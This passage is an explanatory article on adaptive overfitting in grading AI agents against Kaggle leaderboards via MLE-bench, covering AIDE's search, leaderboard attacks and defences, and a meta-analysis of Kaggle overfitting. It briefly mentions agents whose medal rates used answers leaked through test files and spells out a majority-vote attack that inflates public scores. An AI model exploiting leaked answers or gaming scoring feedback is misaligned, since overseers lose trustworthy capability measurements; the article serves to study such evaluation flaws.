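# Adaptive Overfitting When AI Agents Are Scored Against Public Competition Leaderboards

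## How are AI agents scored against Kaggle leaderboards?

Adaptive overfitting is the score inflation that occurs when someone chooses later models based on earlier scores on the same data. If a researcher tests a hundred versions of a model on the same thousand examples and keeps the top scorer, that version will usually score lower on new examples. Its lead came partly from quality and partly from luck with the original examples, and the luck does not carry over.

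Adaptive overfitting is an old problem in statistics and machine learning, and it now affects the grading of AI agents. These agents are language models that, with the help of a surrounding program, write code, run it, read the output and try again. Researchers often measure how well agents do machine learning by giving them old competitions from the website Kaggle and working out where their entries would have placed among the human competitors. The reliability of such a placing depends on who had already used the scoring data and how often.

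### A Kaggle competition

Anthony Goldbloom and Ben Hamner founded Kaggle in 2010 as a place for data science contests (Bönisch and Losaria, 2025, *Kaggle Chronicles*), and Google bought it in 2017. In *Stranded Credentials*, Yao (2026) counts 18.7 million competition entries in Kaggle's public archive up to July 2026.

In a Kaggle competition, an organisation wants something predicted, such as whether a tissue image shows cancer. It supplies training data, which are examples with the right answers (the labels), and a test set of similar examples with the labels withheld. Competitors train a model on the training data and use it to predict the missing labels, and Kaggle scores the predictions by a metric known in advance. In the older format, competitors upload a file of predictions. In the newer one, they submit code, and Kaggle runs it on data they never see. Among medal-eligible competitions,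 Yao counted 26 that took uploaded predictions and none that took code in 2016, compared with 3 and 24 respectively in 2024.

Kaggle divides the test set into two parts, usually at random, according to Packt's *Snooping on the leaderboard*. Scores on one part appear immediately on the public leaderboard, which everyone can see during the competition. Kaggle also scores every submission on the other part but keeps those scores secret until the deadline. It then publishes the private leaderboard, which alone determines the final ranking. A competitor who has led the public leaderboard for a month can finish far down the private one.

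The test set is split into public and private parts because competitors get feedback during the competition. They can often make up to five submissions a day, and competitions often last weeks or months. Over three months, five submissions a day would give a team about 450 scores on the public part. A team that keeps whatever raises its public score will end up fitting that part's quirks, and the private part is used to detect this. Before the deadline, competitors can select two submissions to count for the final ranking, as Packt's *Developing Kaggle Notebooks* describes, so a team that trusts the public leaderboard too much can also choose badly.

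The best finishers receive medals. The cut-offs depend on the number of teams, and each team takes the highest medal it qualifies for.

| Teams in the competition | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10% |
| 100 to 249 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10 teams |
| 250 to 999 | Top 100 teams | Top 50 teams | Top 10 teams plus 0.2% of the field |
| 1,000 or more | Top 10% | Top 5% | Top 10 teams plus 0.2% of the field |

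The extra 0.2% adds one gold medal for every 500 teams, so a competition with 500 teams awards 11 golds and one with 5,000 teams awards 20.

### MLE-bench

*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) uses this system to test agents on 75 finished competitions. The team, at OpenAI, started with 5,673, excluded those organised by Kaggle users, and selected the 75 by hand from the remaining 586. The tasks range from spotting cacti in aerial photographs to finding ink in ancient scrolls. The team judged that an experienced engineer could produce a sensible solution to 22 of them in under two hours, excluding model training time. It rated 38 as medium in complexity and 15 as high. Seven further competitions form a development set, on which people can tune their agents without using the 75.

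Kaggle often does not release test labels even after a competition ends, so for most of the 75 competitions, Chan and colleagues made a new test set from the public training data, typically using a tenth of it. In a few cases the original labels had become public, and they kept the original test set. An agent therefore usually trains on less data than the human competitors had and is scored on different examples. Chan and colleagues checked that each competition's sample submission scored similarly on the old and new test sets, but in their slides presenting the work, they still call the comparisons with humans "not apples-to-apples".

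The agent receives the competition's description, the training data and the unlabelled test examples. It then has 24 hours on a machine with a single graphics processor to save a file of predictions in a set location, without any help. The rules forbid it to write predictions from memory or look up published solutions. Chan and colleagues searched agents' logs and compared their code with popular Kaggle notebooks to catch violations.

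There is no public leaderboard. The agent can send its file to a checker as often as it likes, but the checker reports only whether the file is valid and never returns a score. A human team on Kaggle could collect hundreds of public scores, but an agent under these rules gets none and has to judge its work on labelled data that it holds back from training.

After the run, a grading script computes the competition's metric on the withheld labels and finds where that score would have ranked on a saved copy of the private leaderboard. The team used private leaderboards because it had found that Kaggle submissions sometimes overfit the public ones. It then applied Kaggle's medal cut-offs, even to competitions where Kaggle had awarded no medals.

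This procedure produces two summary figures. The medal rate, which is the figure most people quote, is the share of an agent's competition attempts that reach at least the bronze cut-off. The percentile rank is the share of human entries that a submission would have beaten. Small errors near a cut-off can change the medal rate a great deal. For example, an agent might attempt two competitions once each. In a field of 2,000 teams it beats 1,850, which gives it a percentile rank of 92.5%, 151st place and a bronze medal. In a field of 400 it beats 280, which gives it a percentile rank of 70%, but 121st place is outside the top 100 and earns no medal. The agent's medal rate is 50% and its average percentile rank is about 81%. If some bias lifted the weaker submission from 121st place to 99th, the average percentile rank would rise by less than three points, but the medal rate would double to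 100%.

Both figures also depend on the choice of competitions. Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) reported in *AIDE* that their agent beat 51% of human competitors on average across 16 fairly simple tabular competitions. Chan and colleagues found that models available when that agent first came out would beat the median human in only about 10% of MLE-bench attempts, and they attributed the gap to MLE-bench's harder competitions.

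The best result in the October 2024 paper was a medal rate of 16.9%, from OpenAI's model o1-preview running inside AIDE. AIDE is a scaffold, the program around a language model that runs its code, stores results and determines what it tries next. The choice of scaffold made a big difference. GPT-4o reached 8.7% with AIDE and 0.8% with a general-purpose scaffold called MLAB. When Chan and colleagues gave o1-preview credit for a competition if any one of eight attempts won a medal, its rate was 34.1%. Only the test labels can show which of the eight attempts was the good one. Experimenters call this oracle selection, and the higher rate is best treated as an upper bound on what better selection could gain.

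By February 2026, several developers had reported medal rates above 60%. Chan and colleagues found only nine people who had ever won medals in 75 different Kaggle competitions. The rise in medal rates is real, but the entries behind it are not all comparable. Some agents ran for 12 hours and others for 24 or more, some combined several language models, and some used answers that leaked through the test files, which is now a matter of dispute.

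Chan and colleagues proposed the benchmark as a measure of model autonomy for OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and named similar uses in the policies of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Under such frameworks, a company bases its safety precautions on what its models can do. If an agent's score is too high, the company may take precautions that the model does not yet need. A score that is too low is worse, because the company could mistake a model capable of speeding up AI research for a harmless one.

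### What an agent does with its 24 hours

AIDE, from the company Weco AI, is a good example of how agents work because its procedure is simple and Jiang and colleagues described it exactly. They treat machine learning engineering as a search for the candidate solution with the highest score. Each candidate *s* is a Python script, and *h*(*s*) is its model's score on a validation set, which is labelled data that the script holds back from training.

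AIDE first prompts the language model for a short plan and a complete program that implements it. It runs the program, which trains a model and measures it on the validation set, and then stores the script with its score. After a set number of these drafts, AIDE follows a fixed rule to choose the next step. If a recent script has crashed, it gives the language model the error log and asks it to attempt a repair. Otherwise, it usually takes the best script so far and asks for one change, such as a different optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a model during training), so that any difference in the score has a single likely cause. AIDE stores the scripts as a tree, with each new script linked to the one it modifies.

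The loop repeats until time runs out or, in the MLE-bench experiments, until the tree holds 500 scripts. AIDE then submits

ŝ = argmax *h*(*s*), taken over all the scripts *s* in the tree,

which is to say the script with the best validation score. So the same number does two jobs. It steers the search, by marking the script that AIDE should improve next, and it settles the final choice. A script that got lucky on the validation set will attract further work and may well end up as the submission.

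The MLE-bench results contain a possible sign of adaptive overfitting. Chan and colleagues let GPT-4o run in AIDE for 100 hours per competition and graded its current best script every hour. The medal rate rose to 11.8% over the full run, but the number of medals fell at some points. They attributed the drops to AIDE's imperfect way of selecting its best attempt. It had replaced a script that would have won a medal with one that did better on validation data but worse on the test set. This could be adaptive overfitting or the ordinary noise in comparing two close scores, and the hourly medal counts are not enough to tell which.

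### Where scoring data gets reused

Bias here means a departure from an ideal comparison in which every score that guided someone's choice, and every final grade, came from fresh data. Reusing data *inflates* an agent's result if it makes the agent look stronger against the human competitors than it would in that comparison, and *deflates* the result if it makes the agent look weaker. Reuse can happen within one agent run, across versions of an agent, and among the humans whose scores the agent is compared with. All three can affect the same medal rate, possibly in different directions.

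**Inside one agent run**, the agent checks the same validation set repeatedly, perhaps hundreds of times. Overfitting to that set inflates its validation score but not its medal rate, because it is graded on other data. Overfitting can lower its result, though, because the agent may pass over its best script for one that scored higher on validation by luck. The grade is still accurate, since the agent did submit the weaker script. Test-set feedback is any signal from the test labels, such as a score or a notice that a submission would have won a medal. If the agent receives it during the run, it can choose scripts using the data used to grade it, which inflates its result.

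Developers reuse the test sets across versions of an agent when they run it on MLE-bench's 75 competitions, look at the medal rate, change a prompt or a search rule, run it again and publish the version that did best. This can inflate the published medal rate even if no single run sees a test label. MLE-bench provides seven separate development competitions so that developers don't need to tune on the 75. But developers grade their agents on their own machines, so little besides their own restraint keeps them from doing so.

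The human competitors against whom agents are ranked reused the public part of Kaggle's test set. Months of feedback pushed up their public leaderboard scores, so ranking agents on that leaderboard would make the agents look worse by comparison. Ranking on the private leaderboard removes most of that effect but can introduce the opposite one. Teams that followed the public leaderboard too closely may have selected the wrong two submissions for final scoring, leaving them with lower private scores than their best work would have earned. An agent that beats those lower scores has an inflated result, even if neither it nor its developers ever reused a test label.

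## How far can repeated submissions inflate a score in theory?

How much repeated submissions can inflate a score depends on the size of the test set, the number of submissions and, above all, whether later submissions are adapted to earlier scores. The mathematics is simplest for accuracy, the share of rows a model labels correctly.

### Models fixed in advance

Suppose a researcher writes *k* models before seeing any score, then measures each one on *n* test rows drawn at random from the same source as future data. Each model has a measured accuracy on those rows and a true accuracy, which is what it would score on an unlimited supply of new rows. For a single model, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the two differ by more than some amount *ε*:

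P(|measured − true| > *ε*) ≤ 2 exp(−2*ε*²*n*)

The chance that at least one of the *k* models is off by that much cannot exceed the sum of the *k* separate chances. This step is called the union bound, and it gives at most 2*k* exp(−2*ε*²*n*). Setting that equal to a small failure probability *δ* and solving for *ε* gives

*ε* = √(ln(2*k*/*δ*) / 2*n*),

which is of order √(log *k* / *n*). The logarithm makes extra models very cheap. With 10,000 test rows and a 5% failure probability, the bound is 1.4 percentage points for one model, 2.3 for a thousand and 3.0 for a million. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, proved that no scoring rule can guarantee a smaller order of error than this, even for models fixed in advance.

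The argument fails once models depend on earlier scores, because Hoeffding's inequality requires a model that is independent of the test rows. A competitor who studies a thousand scores and then builds a new model has put information about the test rows into it. Raising *k* by one to count the new model is not enough, because different test rows would have produced different scores and so a different model. The union bound therefore has to cover every model the competitor might have submitted.

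Hardt and Recht count those possible models with a tree in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (2021). The root is the first submission. Its accuracy on *n* rows can take *n* + 1 values, and each value may lead the competitor to a different second submission. Each of those also has *n* + 1 possible scores, so after *k* rounds the tree holds up to about (*n* + 1)^*k* models. Putting that number into the union bound raises the error bound to order √(*k* log(*n* + 1) / *n*). For 10,000 rows and 1,000 submissions, this comes to 68 percentage points, which is too loose to be useful.

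### The majority-vote attack

A useless guarantee does not prove that anything will go wrong. Blum and Hardt showed that it can, with an attack that needs no data and no machine learning. The version that Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, published as code works as follows on a test set with yes-or-no labels:

1. Submit *k* files of random guesses and note their public scores.
2. Flip every answer in each file that scored below 50%, which turns a score of 49.6% into 50.4%.
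3. For each row, take the majority vote of the *k* files, and submit the result.

Take 10,000 public labels and 1,000 random files. A random file scores 50% on average, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point, and its typical distance from 50% in either direction is about 0.4 points. After the flipping, every file is at or above 50%, and the average is 50.4%. So on any given row, each file is right with a probability of about 0.504. Out of 1,000 votes, about 504 should be correct, with a standard deviation of about 16. The majority is right if more than 500 are correct, and 500 is a quarter of a standard deviation below the expected number. The probability of this is about 60%. In general, the expected public accuracy is

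Φ(√(2*k* / π*n*)),

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*.

The same file scores 50% on the private leaderboard. The private labels did not affect any score the attacker saw, so the flips and votes are still random guesses on those rows. The attacker does not need to know which rows are public.

Without adaptation, luck alone achieves far less. If the attacker simply kept the best of the 1,000 random files, its expected public score would be about 51.6%. The gap widens quickly as submissions increase:

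| Random files submitted (10,000 public labels) | Best single file | Majority vote after flipping | Private accuracy of either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50.8% | 51.0% | 50% |
| 100 | 51.3% | 53.2% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 51.6% | 60.0% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 51.9% | 78.8% | 50% |

The inflation from the vote grows like √(*k*/*n*) until it becomes large, while the inflation from picking the best file grows only like √(log *k* / *n*). Yet the attack is barely adaptive, since only the last of its 1,001 submissions uses earlier scores. Blum and Hardt's original version discards files with more than 50% error instead of flipping them, which leaves about half as many votes and a public accuracy of about 57%.

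Kaggle's main defences are limiting submissions and rounding scores. The limit helps, but a team that made five submissions a day for three months could still reach about 57% with the flipping version. Rounding to five decimal places does almost nothing to prevent the attack, which Blum and Hardt proved works as long as reported scores are accurate to within 1/√*n*, or one percentage point for 10,000 rows.

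### The reusable holdout

An analyst can also inflate a score without intending to cheat. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a simulated analyst with 10,000 training rows, 10,000 holdout rows (data set aside for checking) and 10,000 variables, all of them pure noise. The analyst found variables that correlated with the label in the training data and kept those whose correlation had the same sign and a reasonable size in the holdout data, which looks like good practice. The analyst then combined the 500 variables with the strongest training correlations into a simple classifier. Its accuracy was over 63% on both sets, even though no classifier could be expected to beat 50% on new data.

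Dwork and colleagues' remedy, an algorithm called Thresholdout, stands between the analyst and the holdout set. For each model that the analyst wants to check, it does the following:

1. It computes the model's accuracy on the training set and on the holdout set.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, to which it adds some random noise, it returns the training accuracy. The analyst learns only that the model has not noticeably overfitted.
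3. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout accuracy with noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

The noise gives the procedure a property called differential privacy, which computer scientists first developed to protect people whose records are in a database. Replacing any one row hardly changes the probability of any answer. The analyst's later models therefore cannot depend much on any one holdout row, which is enough to prove that their holdout accuracy stays close to their true accuracy. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the number of holdout rows, provided that the number of overfitted models grows more slowly than the square of the number of rows.

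In the noise experiment, Thresholdout kept the analyst from overfitting the holdout set. In a second experiment, where 20 of the variables had a weak real link to the label, the analyst still found a good classifier. Both experiments used much looser settings than the proof requires. With the constants in Dwork and colleagues' theorem, guaranteeing accuracy to within four points over 1,000 questions takes about 11 million holdout rows, even with a budget of one. The theorem explains why the method works but is little help in deciding how large a real holdout set should be.

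Dwork and colleagues also described a simpler method, SparseValidate, which returns a single bit, such as whether a model's holdout accuracy is above a threshold. It stops after a set number of "failed" answers. If failures are rare, a short message could describe everything the analyst has learned, so the analyst could have reached relatively few models and the union bound works again.

### The Ladder

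A competition needs less than a reusable holdout provides. It has to know how good the best submission is, but it does not need an accurate score for every submission. Blum and Hardt built their scoring rule, the Ladder, on this difference. It works with error rates, where lower is better, and has a fixed margin *η*:

1. Compute the new submission's error on the public test rows.
2. If this is lower than the best reported error by more than *η*, report it, rounded to the nearest multiple of *η*, and make it the new best.
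3. Otherwise, report the old best again.

Blum and Hardt measure the rule's performance by its leaderboard error, the largest gap at any point in the competition between the reported best error and the true error of the best model so far. They prove that with a suitable margin, the leaderboard error is at most of order (log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3), however the competitor chooses the submissions.

The proof counts possible models in the same kind of tree. Errors lie between 0 and 1, and each new record lowers the reported error by about *η*, so there can be only about 1/*η* records. In all other rounds, the competitor sees the old best again. A list of the rounds with a record and the value reported in each is therefore enough to reconstruct everything the competitor has seen. That list takes roughly (1/*η*) log(*k*/*η*) bits, which limits the number of models in the tree. Hoeffding's inequality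 and the union bound then give a statistical error of about √(log(*kn*) / *ηn*), and the margin adds an error of at most *η*. A larger margin reduces the statistical error because fewer scores are released, but it hides more real progress. The two errors balance when *η* is about (log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3), which is where the cube root comes from.

This guarantee is weak for a modest competition. With 10,000 public rows and 1,000 submissions, the theorem bounds the error at roughly 16 percentage points with 95% confidence, which is worse than the ten points that the majority-vote attack gains on an ordinary leaderboard. The guarantee is more useful when there are many more submissions. With a million, the Ladder's bound rises only to about 19 points, while submitting a million random files to an ordinary leaderboard would reveal practically every label.

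The Ladder did much better in experiments than the theorem guarantees. Blum and Hardt tested a version that sets its own margin, since the right one is hard to guess in advance. It reports a new score only if the improvement exceeds *s*/√*n*, where *s* is the standard deviation of the row-by-row differences between the new submission and the current best. They described this test as a heuristic because it ignores the adaptivity that the Ladder is meant to handle. They simulated the attack on 4,000 public labels and changed it to keep only the random files that set a record, since the attacker now learned nothing from the others. The reported score was no more inflated than the luckiest of the random files would be by chance. Each record makes the next one harder to reach, so the attacker gets only about log *k* useful scores.

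The Ladder also has to be fair to honest competitors. Blum and Hardt used it to rerun a Kaggle competition on predicting photo quality, with 1,785 submissions from 200 teams, and found only small swaps in rank among the top ten.

### Breaking and repairing the Ladder

Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues (2016), in *Reducing Overfitting in Challenge-Based Competitions*, found a way to overfit the Ladder when the test set is small. They organised biomedical competitions, where the only data may come from a few hundred patients. Their attacker first submits one model for each available variable. The last model to set a record must contain a variable that fits the public labels well, perhaps by chance. The attacker keeps that variable, submits a new series of models that each add one more, and again keeps the variable added by the last model to set a record.

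Chaibub Neto and colleagues tried this on simulated data with 120 rows and 1,000 variables unrelated to the outcome. They split the rows about equally into training, public and final test sets. After ten rounds, which take nearly 10,000 submissions, the mean squared error on the Ladder's public leaderboard was around 0.4. The expected error on the final test set was close to 1, the same as for a model that always predicts the average. They saw the same kind of overfitting with brain scan measurements from an Alzheimer's competition after shuffling the outcomes. Requiring stronger evidence before reporting a new best score reduced the overfitting.

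The attack is consistent with Blum and Hardt's theorem, because with about 40 public rows the theorem's error bound is too large to rule anything out. The attack shows that the Ladder still leaks information, since each new record score is released almost exactly. Chaibub Neto and colleagues therefore proposed releasing a less exact score, averaged over several random resamples of the public rows, and this version of the Ladder overfitted less in their experiments.

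Hardt's 2017 Shaky Ladder adds random noise both to the comparison with the previous best score and to the score it reports. Using differential privacy, he proved a leaderboard error of about 1/*n*^0.4, ignoring logarithms, compared with about 1/*n*^0.33 for the original Ladder. For *n* = 10,000 rows, and ignoring constants, those rates give errors of 2.5 and 4.6 points. The best conceivable rate, 1/√*n*, gives one point.

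He also showed why the original Ladder could not do as well. The ordinary majority-vote attack soon stops working on it because new random files no longer set records. But an attacker who already knows the labels of some easy rows can deliberately get many of them wrong at first, then correct a few at a time, lowering the error of each new file just enough to give it another chance at a record. Hardt used this idea to prove that no rule that reports nearly exact scores whenever it gives feedback can beat the rate of 1/*n*^0.33. In his simulations of the majority-vote attack, noise about three times as large as the natural spread of a random file's score removed most of the inflation. For 10,000 labels, that noise is about 1.5 percentage points, which would also hide many of the differences between leading teams.

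### Limits on any scoring rule

The Ladder does not give every submission a new score. Two results from 2014 showed that any rule that does, and that a computer can run in a reasonable time, can accurately score only a limited number of adaptive submissions. In *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard*, Hardt and Ullman (2014) studied questions about averages, such as a model's accuracy on the whole population. They proved that no efficient method with *n* rows of data can give valid answers to slightly more than *n*³ such questions if each may depend on earlier answers. If the questions are fixed in advance, an efficient method can answer exponentially many.

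Steinke and Ullman (2014) lowered the limit to the order of *n*² in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*. The limit can't go much lower, because efficient methods can already handle about *n*² questions. Their proof assumes, as most of modern cryptography does, that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Methods with unlimited computing time can answer exponentially many adaptive questions from the same *n* rows, so the limit comes from computation, not a shortage of data.

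For 10,000 rows, *n*² is 100 million, far more submissions than any Kaggle team makes. An ordinary leaderboard becomes unreliable long before this limit matters. The hardness results matter mainly because they explain the Ladder's design. Blum and Hardt avoided the limit by not requiring accurate scores for submissions that do not improve on the best so far.

### When there are many notions of "best"

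The Ladder assumes that there is one best submission. Modern benchmarks often report results on many tasks, and users may care about different ones. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) studies what happens to the Ladder's guarantee in this case. In its setting, each model has a score on each of *d* criteria, and a user can ask for the best model under any weighting of them. The leaderboard only has to report the best value so far under that weighting.

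When there is only one criterion, a model has to beat the previous record before the leaderboard reveals anything new, but when there are several, a model that is mediocre overall may still be the best under some weighting of them. Suppose three models have error rates of (0.1, 0.9), (0.4, 0.4) and (0.9, 0.1) on two tasks. The second beats the first if both tasks count equally, and the third beats both if only the second task counts. Each model sets a record under some weighting, so each can reveal information about the test rows.

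Allouah and Duchi call the largest possible number of such successive records, each by at least a fixed margin, the *frontier capacity*. It can grow exponentially with the number of criteria. This leads to a sharp change in how many test rows a leaderboard needs in the worst case, for a fixed accuracy:

- If the number of criteria is fixed, the required number of rows grows like log *k*, as it does for the Ladder.
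- If the number of criteria is at least some constant times log *k*, the required number grows like √*k*, which is as bad as giving an accurate score to every adaptive submission.

Since log *k* is small even for large *k*, it does not take many criteria to lose the Ladder's advantage, although the theorem does not specify the constant. The proof constructs a series of models that each set a record under a known weighting, and each model's score encodes the answer to an arbitrary question about the test data. The leaderboard therefore reveals every answer. Naming only the winner does not prevent this, because the attacker can enter a competing model with a known score and find the hidden score by repeated comparison.

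Allowing fewer comparisons helps. If users can rank models on only one criterion at a time, the number of criteria has to be of order *k*, rather than log *k*, before the penalty reaches √*k*. Allouah and Duchi also designed a Frontier Ladder, which keeps a new result only if it clearly improves the best value under some weighting of the criteria, and adds noise to the results it keeps. It roughly matches their lower bounds.

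Allouah and Duchi then tested their attack on saved results from four language-model benchmarks. They split each benchmark's questions into a reused part, which supplied the feedback, and a held-out part for checking. They chose two models with different strengths and created thousands of "routers", each of which randomly assigns every prompt to one model or the other. They then combined the routers that scored well on the reused part by majority vote into a final router, which was the only adaptive submission.

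They compared two kinds of feedback. With restricted feedback, the attacker saw a router's overall score only if it was a new record. With richer feedback, the attacker saw a router's score on every task unless an earlier submission was at least as good on all of them and better on at least one. The score gap below is the 90th percentile, over 250 trials, of the largest difference between the best published score and the best score on held-out questions. A false winner is a final router that beat all the real models on the reused questions but not on the held-out ones.

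| Benchmark | Score gap, richer feedback | Score gap, overall records only | False winners, richer feedback | False winners, overall records only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 6.4 points | 3.9 points | 93.2% | 56.0% |
| LiveBench | 10.5 points | 7.2 points | 88.4% | 76.0% |
| HELM Lite | 4.6 points | 2.0 points | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 11.9 points | 3.5 points | 100% | 61.2% |

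The final router did not come first on the held-out questions in any trial. The attacks used 2,048 random routers on LiveBench and 32,768 on the others, far more than a normal developer would submit. Requiring a larger improvement before releasing a result reduced the number of false winners but did not eliminate them. With a required margin of half a percentage point on HELM Capabilities, 66.8% of trials still produced a false winner under the richer feedback, and 8.4% did under the restricted feedback.

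These results matter to anyone who tunes an agent on a collection of Kaggle competitions. A developer who runs an agent on MLE-bench sees 75 separate competition results as well as a medal rate, and can respond to any of them. Allouah and Duchi weaken the argument that developers are protected from overfitting because, like the Ladder, they respond only to clear improvements over the previous best. Their work does not show how often scores become inflated in ordinary development, with no attacker.

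### From the worst case to ordinary use

Worst-case theory is most directly useful for judging the private leaderboard. No competitor's model can depend on the leaderboard's secret scores, so the bound for models fixed in advance applies. If 2,000 teams each select two submissions and there are 10,000 private rows, then with 95% probability all 4,000 measured accuracies are within 2.4 percentage points of their true values. This bound no longer applies once researchers use the same labels to choose between versions of an agent.

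For feedback that competitors do see, the theory shows that many submissions, few rows and detailed scores make overfitting possible, but it does not predict how much will occur. AIDE, for example, may compare 500 scripts on one validation set. If that set has 1,000 rows, the bound for 500 scripts fixed in advance is 7 points, while a majority-vote attack with 500 random files would gain 21 points. AIDE's scripts are neither fixed in advance nor random, so neither number predicts how much AIDE will overfit. The agent also has the validation labels, which the theory assumes are hidden, so a script that trained on them could inflate its score even further.

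Real competitors also differ from the attacker in that they submit trained models, which tend to get the same rows right and wrong. Hardt and Recht point out that this similarity leaves far fewer distinct possibilities in the tree than the worst case allows. Consistent with this, *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* found little evidence of substantial overfitting across more than a hundred Kaggle competitions.

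## Did human competitors overfit Kaggle's public leaderboards?

Kaggle's split between public and private scores makes it possible to test for adaptive overfitting. Competitors who overfitted the public part of the test set should have better public scores than private ones. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues compared the two across 120 competitions and found that most public scores were close to the private ones. In some competitions, however, the public leader finished far down the final rankings, and several critics think that winning is largely luck.

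### Why public and private scores differ

A model that scores 91% in public and 89% in private has not necessarily overfitted. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, split gaps of this kind into parts, and the same arithmetic works for Kaggle:

public − private = (public − *a*) + (*a* − *b*) + (*b* − private)

Here *a* is the model's accuracy on unlimited data like the public rows, and *b* is its accuracy on unlimited data like the private rows. Adaptive overfitting raises the public score above *a*, but luck can do the same if the public rows happen to suit the model. The difference between *a* and *b* is distribution shift, which arises when an organiser draws the public and private rows differently, for example taking the public rows from May and the private rows from June. The last bracket is luck with the private rows.

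The gap between public and private scores varies less by chance when there are more rows. For a model with a true accuracy of 90%, the gap has a standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points with 1,000 public and 1,000 private rows, and 0.13 points with 100,000 of each. A two-point drop would be unremarkable in the smaller competition, but chance would almost never produce one in the larger competition.

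Comparing many submissions helps separate the causes. Distribution shift should affect a team's first submission, made before any feedback, about as much as its last. Adaptive overfitting should be worse in submissions made after more feedback. If it were severe, public scores would keep rising through the competition while private scores stayed flat.

### The 120 competitions

Roelofs and colleagues took their data from Meta Kaggle, Kaggle's public archive. They kept classification competitions that had at least 1,000 submissions before the deadline and used a metric shared by at least ten competitions. This left 34 competitions scored by accuracy and 86 scored by other metrics.

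They studied the accuracy competitions most closely, first plotting each submission's private accuracy against its public accuracy. In 33 of the 34 competitions, a straight line fitted to the points lay close to the diagonal, where the two scores are equal. Submissions that scored higher on the public leaderboard also scored higher on the private one, by about the same amount.

The leaders could still have overfit, so the researchers repeated the comparison for the top 10% of submissions by public accuracy. In the four competitions with the most submissions, two of the fitted lines stayed near the diagonal and two moved off it by about one percentage point. Private scores were lower than public ones in a contest to predict insurance purchases for Allstate, but higher in a speech recognition contest, which is the opposite of what overfitting would produce. Selecting submissions by public score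 favors those that were lucky on the public data, so a small drop among the leaders would be expected even if nobody had adapted to the feedback.

The significance test was stricter. For each submission, Roelofs and colleagues did the following:

1. They counted its errors on the whole test set, public and private together.
2. They imagined dividing the rows at random into two parts of the original sizes.
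3. They calculated the probability that such a division would produce a gap at least as large as the real one. This is the p-value.

If only chance were at work, the p-values would be spread evenly between 0 and 1. Most of the curves for the four largest competitions had more small p-values than that. The top 10% of submissions had the smallest p-values and first submissions came closest to an even spread, which is the order adaptive overfitting would create.

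The test has two weaknesses as evidence of overfitting, which Roelofs and colleagues acknowledged. It treats each submission as if it had its own random split, but all of them shared one, so hundreds of similar models can produce hundreds of similar p-values. It also detects tiny effects when there are many rows. The Allstate contest had 59,657 public and 139,199 private rows, and accuracies were around 55%, so a gap of only one point is about four standard deviations and has a probability below 1 in 10,000 of arising by chance. One of the paper's referees suggested saying that there was strong evidence of overfitting but its extent was mild, which summarizes the results better than "little to no signs", the phrase in the paper's conclusion.

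The number of public rows is also unclear for one of the four competitions, which asked entrants to predict how people would vote and received 35,247 submissions. The number is 249,344 in the paper's main text but 696 in the appendix. The competition's p-values were close to what chance would produce. That would be more surprising with only 696 rows, though mild overfitting would also be harder to detect.

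### The exceptions

For each accuracy competition, Roelofs and colleagues averaged the difference between public and private accuracy over all submissions. Most averages were between −2 and +2 points and spread evenly around zero. Five competitions had larger positive gaps, and their appendix gives a probable cause for each.

| Competition | Public rows | Private rows | Likely cause of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
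| TAU Robot Surface Detection | 852 | 853 | The organisers cut up time series and put separate stretches in each part |
| DecMeg2014, on brain recordings | 1,745 | 2,313 | The data came from only seven people, and the split followed the person |
| PadhAI, on detecting text | 90 | 210 | Very few rows |
| 2019 1st ML month with KaKR | 209 | 209 | Very few rows |
| Prediction Reviews Sentiment Analysis (Light) | 400 | 100 | Very few rows |

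With 209 rows in each part and an accuracy of 80%, chance alone gives the gap a standard deviation of almost four points. Averaging over thousands of submissions does not remove this variation, because they are all scored on the same rows. If the private rows happen to be hard, nearly everyone's score falls. In the last two competitions in the table, the gap also shrank among the very best submissions, where adaptive overfitting should have been worst. Based on all the accuracy results, Roelofs and colleagues suggested 10,000 rows as a reasonable minimum for a test set, but noted that a reliable recommendation would need broader research.

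For the other 86 competitions, they could compare scores but could not test whether the differences were due to chance. An accuracy score is enough to calculate how many rows a model got right, and from that the effect of chance. The other metrics measure the quality of rankings or predicted probabilities, and calculating their margin of error requires the individual predictions, which Meta Kaggle does not include. The plots for these competitions looked much like those for accuracy, with more scatter among the top scores.

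The appendix lists 14 exceptions in this group. In some, competitors knew which rows were public. In others, the organisers split the data by date or person, or released the test set in two stages. One contest on cancer treatment needed a second test set because a team had found the first, including its labels, on a public website.

Excluding these cases makes sense for isolating adaptive overfitting, but it makes the results less representative of real use. Another referee pointed out that splitting brain recordings by person was right, since a useful model has to work on people who weren't in its training data. The referee had found adaptive overfitting especially troublesome when two datasets were similar but drawn in slightly different ways. The analysis also left out regression, where competitors predict a quantity such as a price.

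Roelofs and colleagues then questioned whether practices such as limiting test-set reuse make machine learning more reliable. Their data cannot answer this question because Kaggle limits daily submissions and awards prizes based on hidden scores. These rules gave competitors good reason not to optimize for the public leaderboard, and it is unclear what they would have done without the rules.

### Leaders who fell

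The clearest individual case of adaptive overfitting comes from the 2014 Higgs Boson Machine Learning Challenge, in which nearly 2,000 people tried to separate simulated Higgs boson decays from other particle collisions. In *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets*, Rousseau and Ustyuzhanin (2020) report that Luboš Motl's team led the public leaderboard but finished eighth. The team had said it adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to improve its public score.

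The metric made this kind of tuning easy. Competitors had to choose which collisions to label as Higgs decays, and Kaggle calculated

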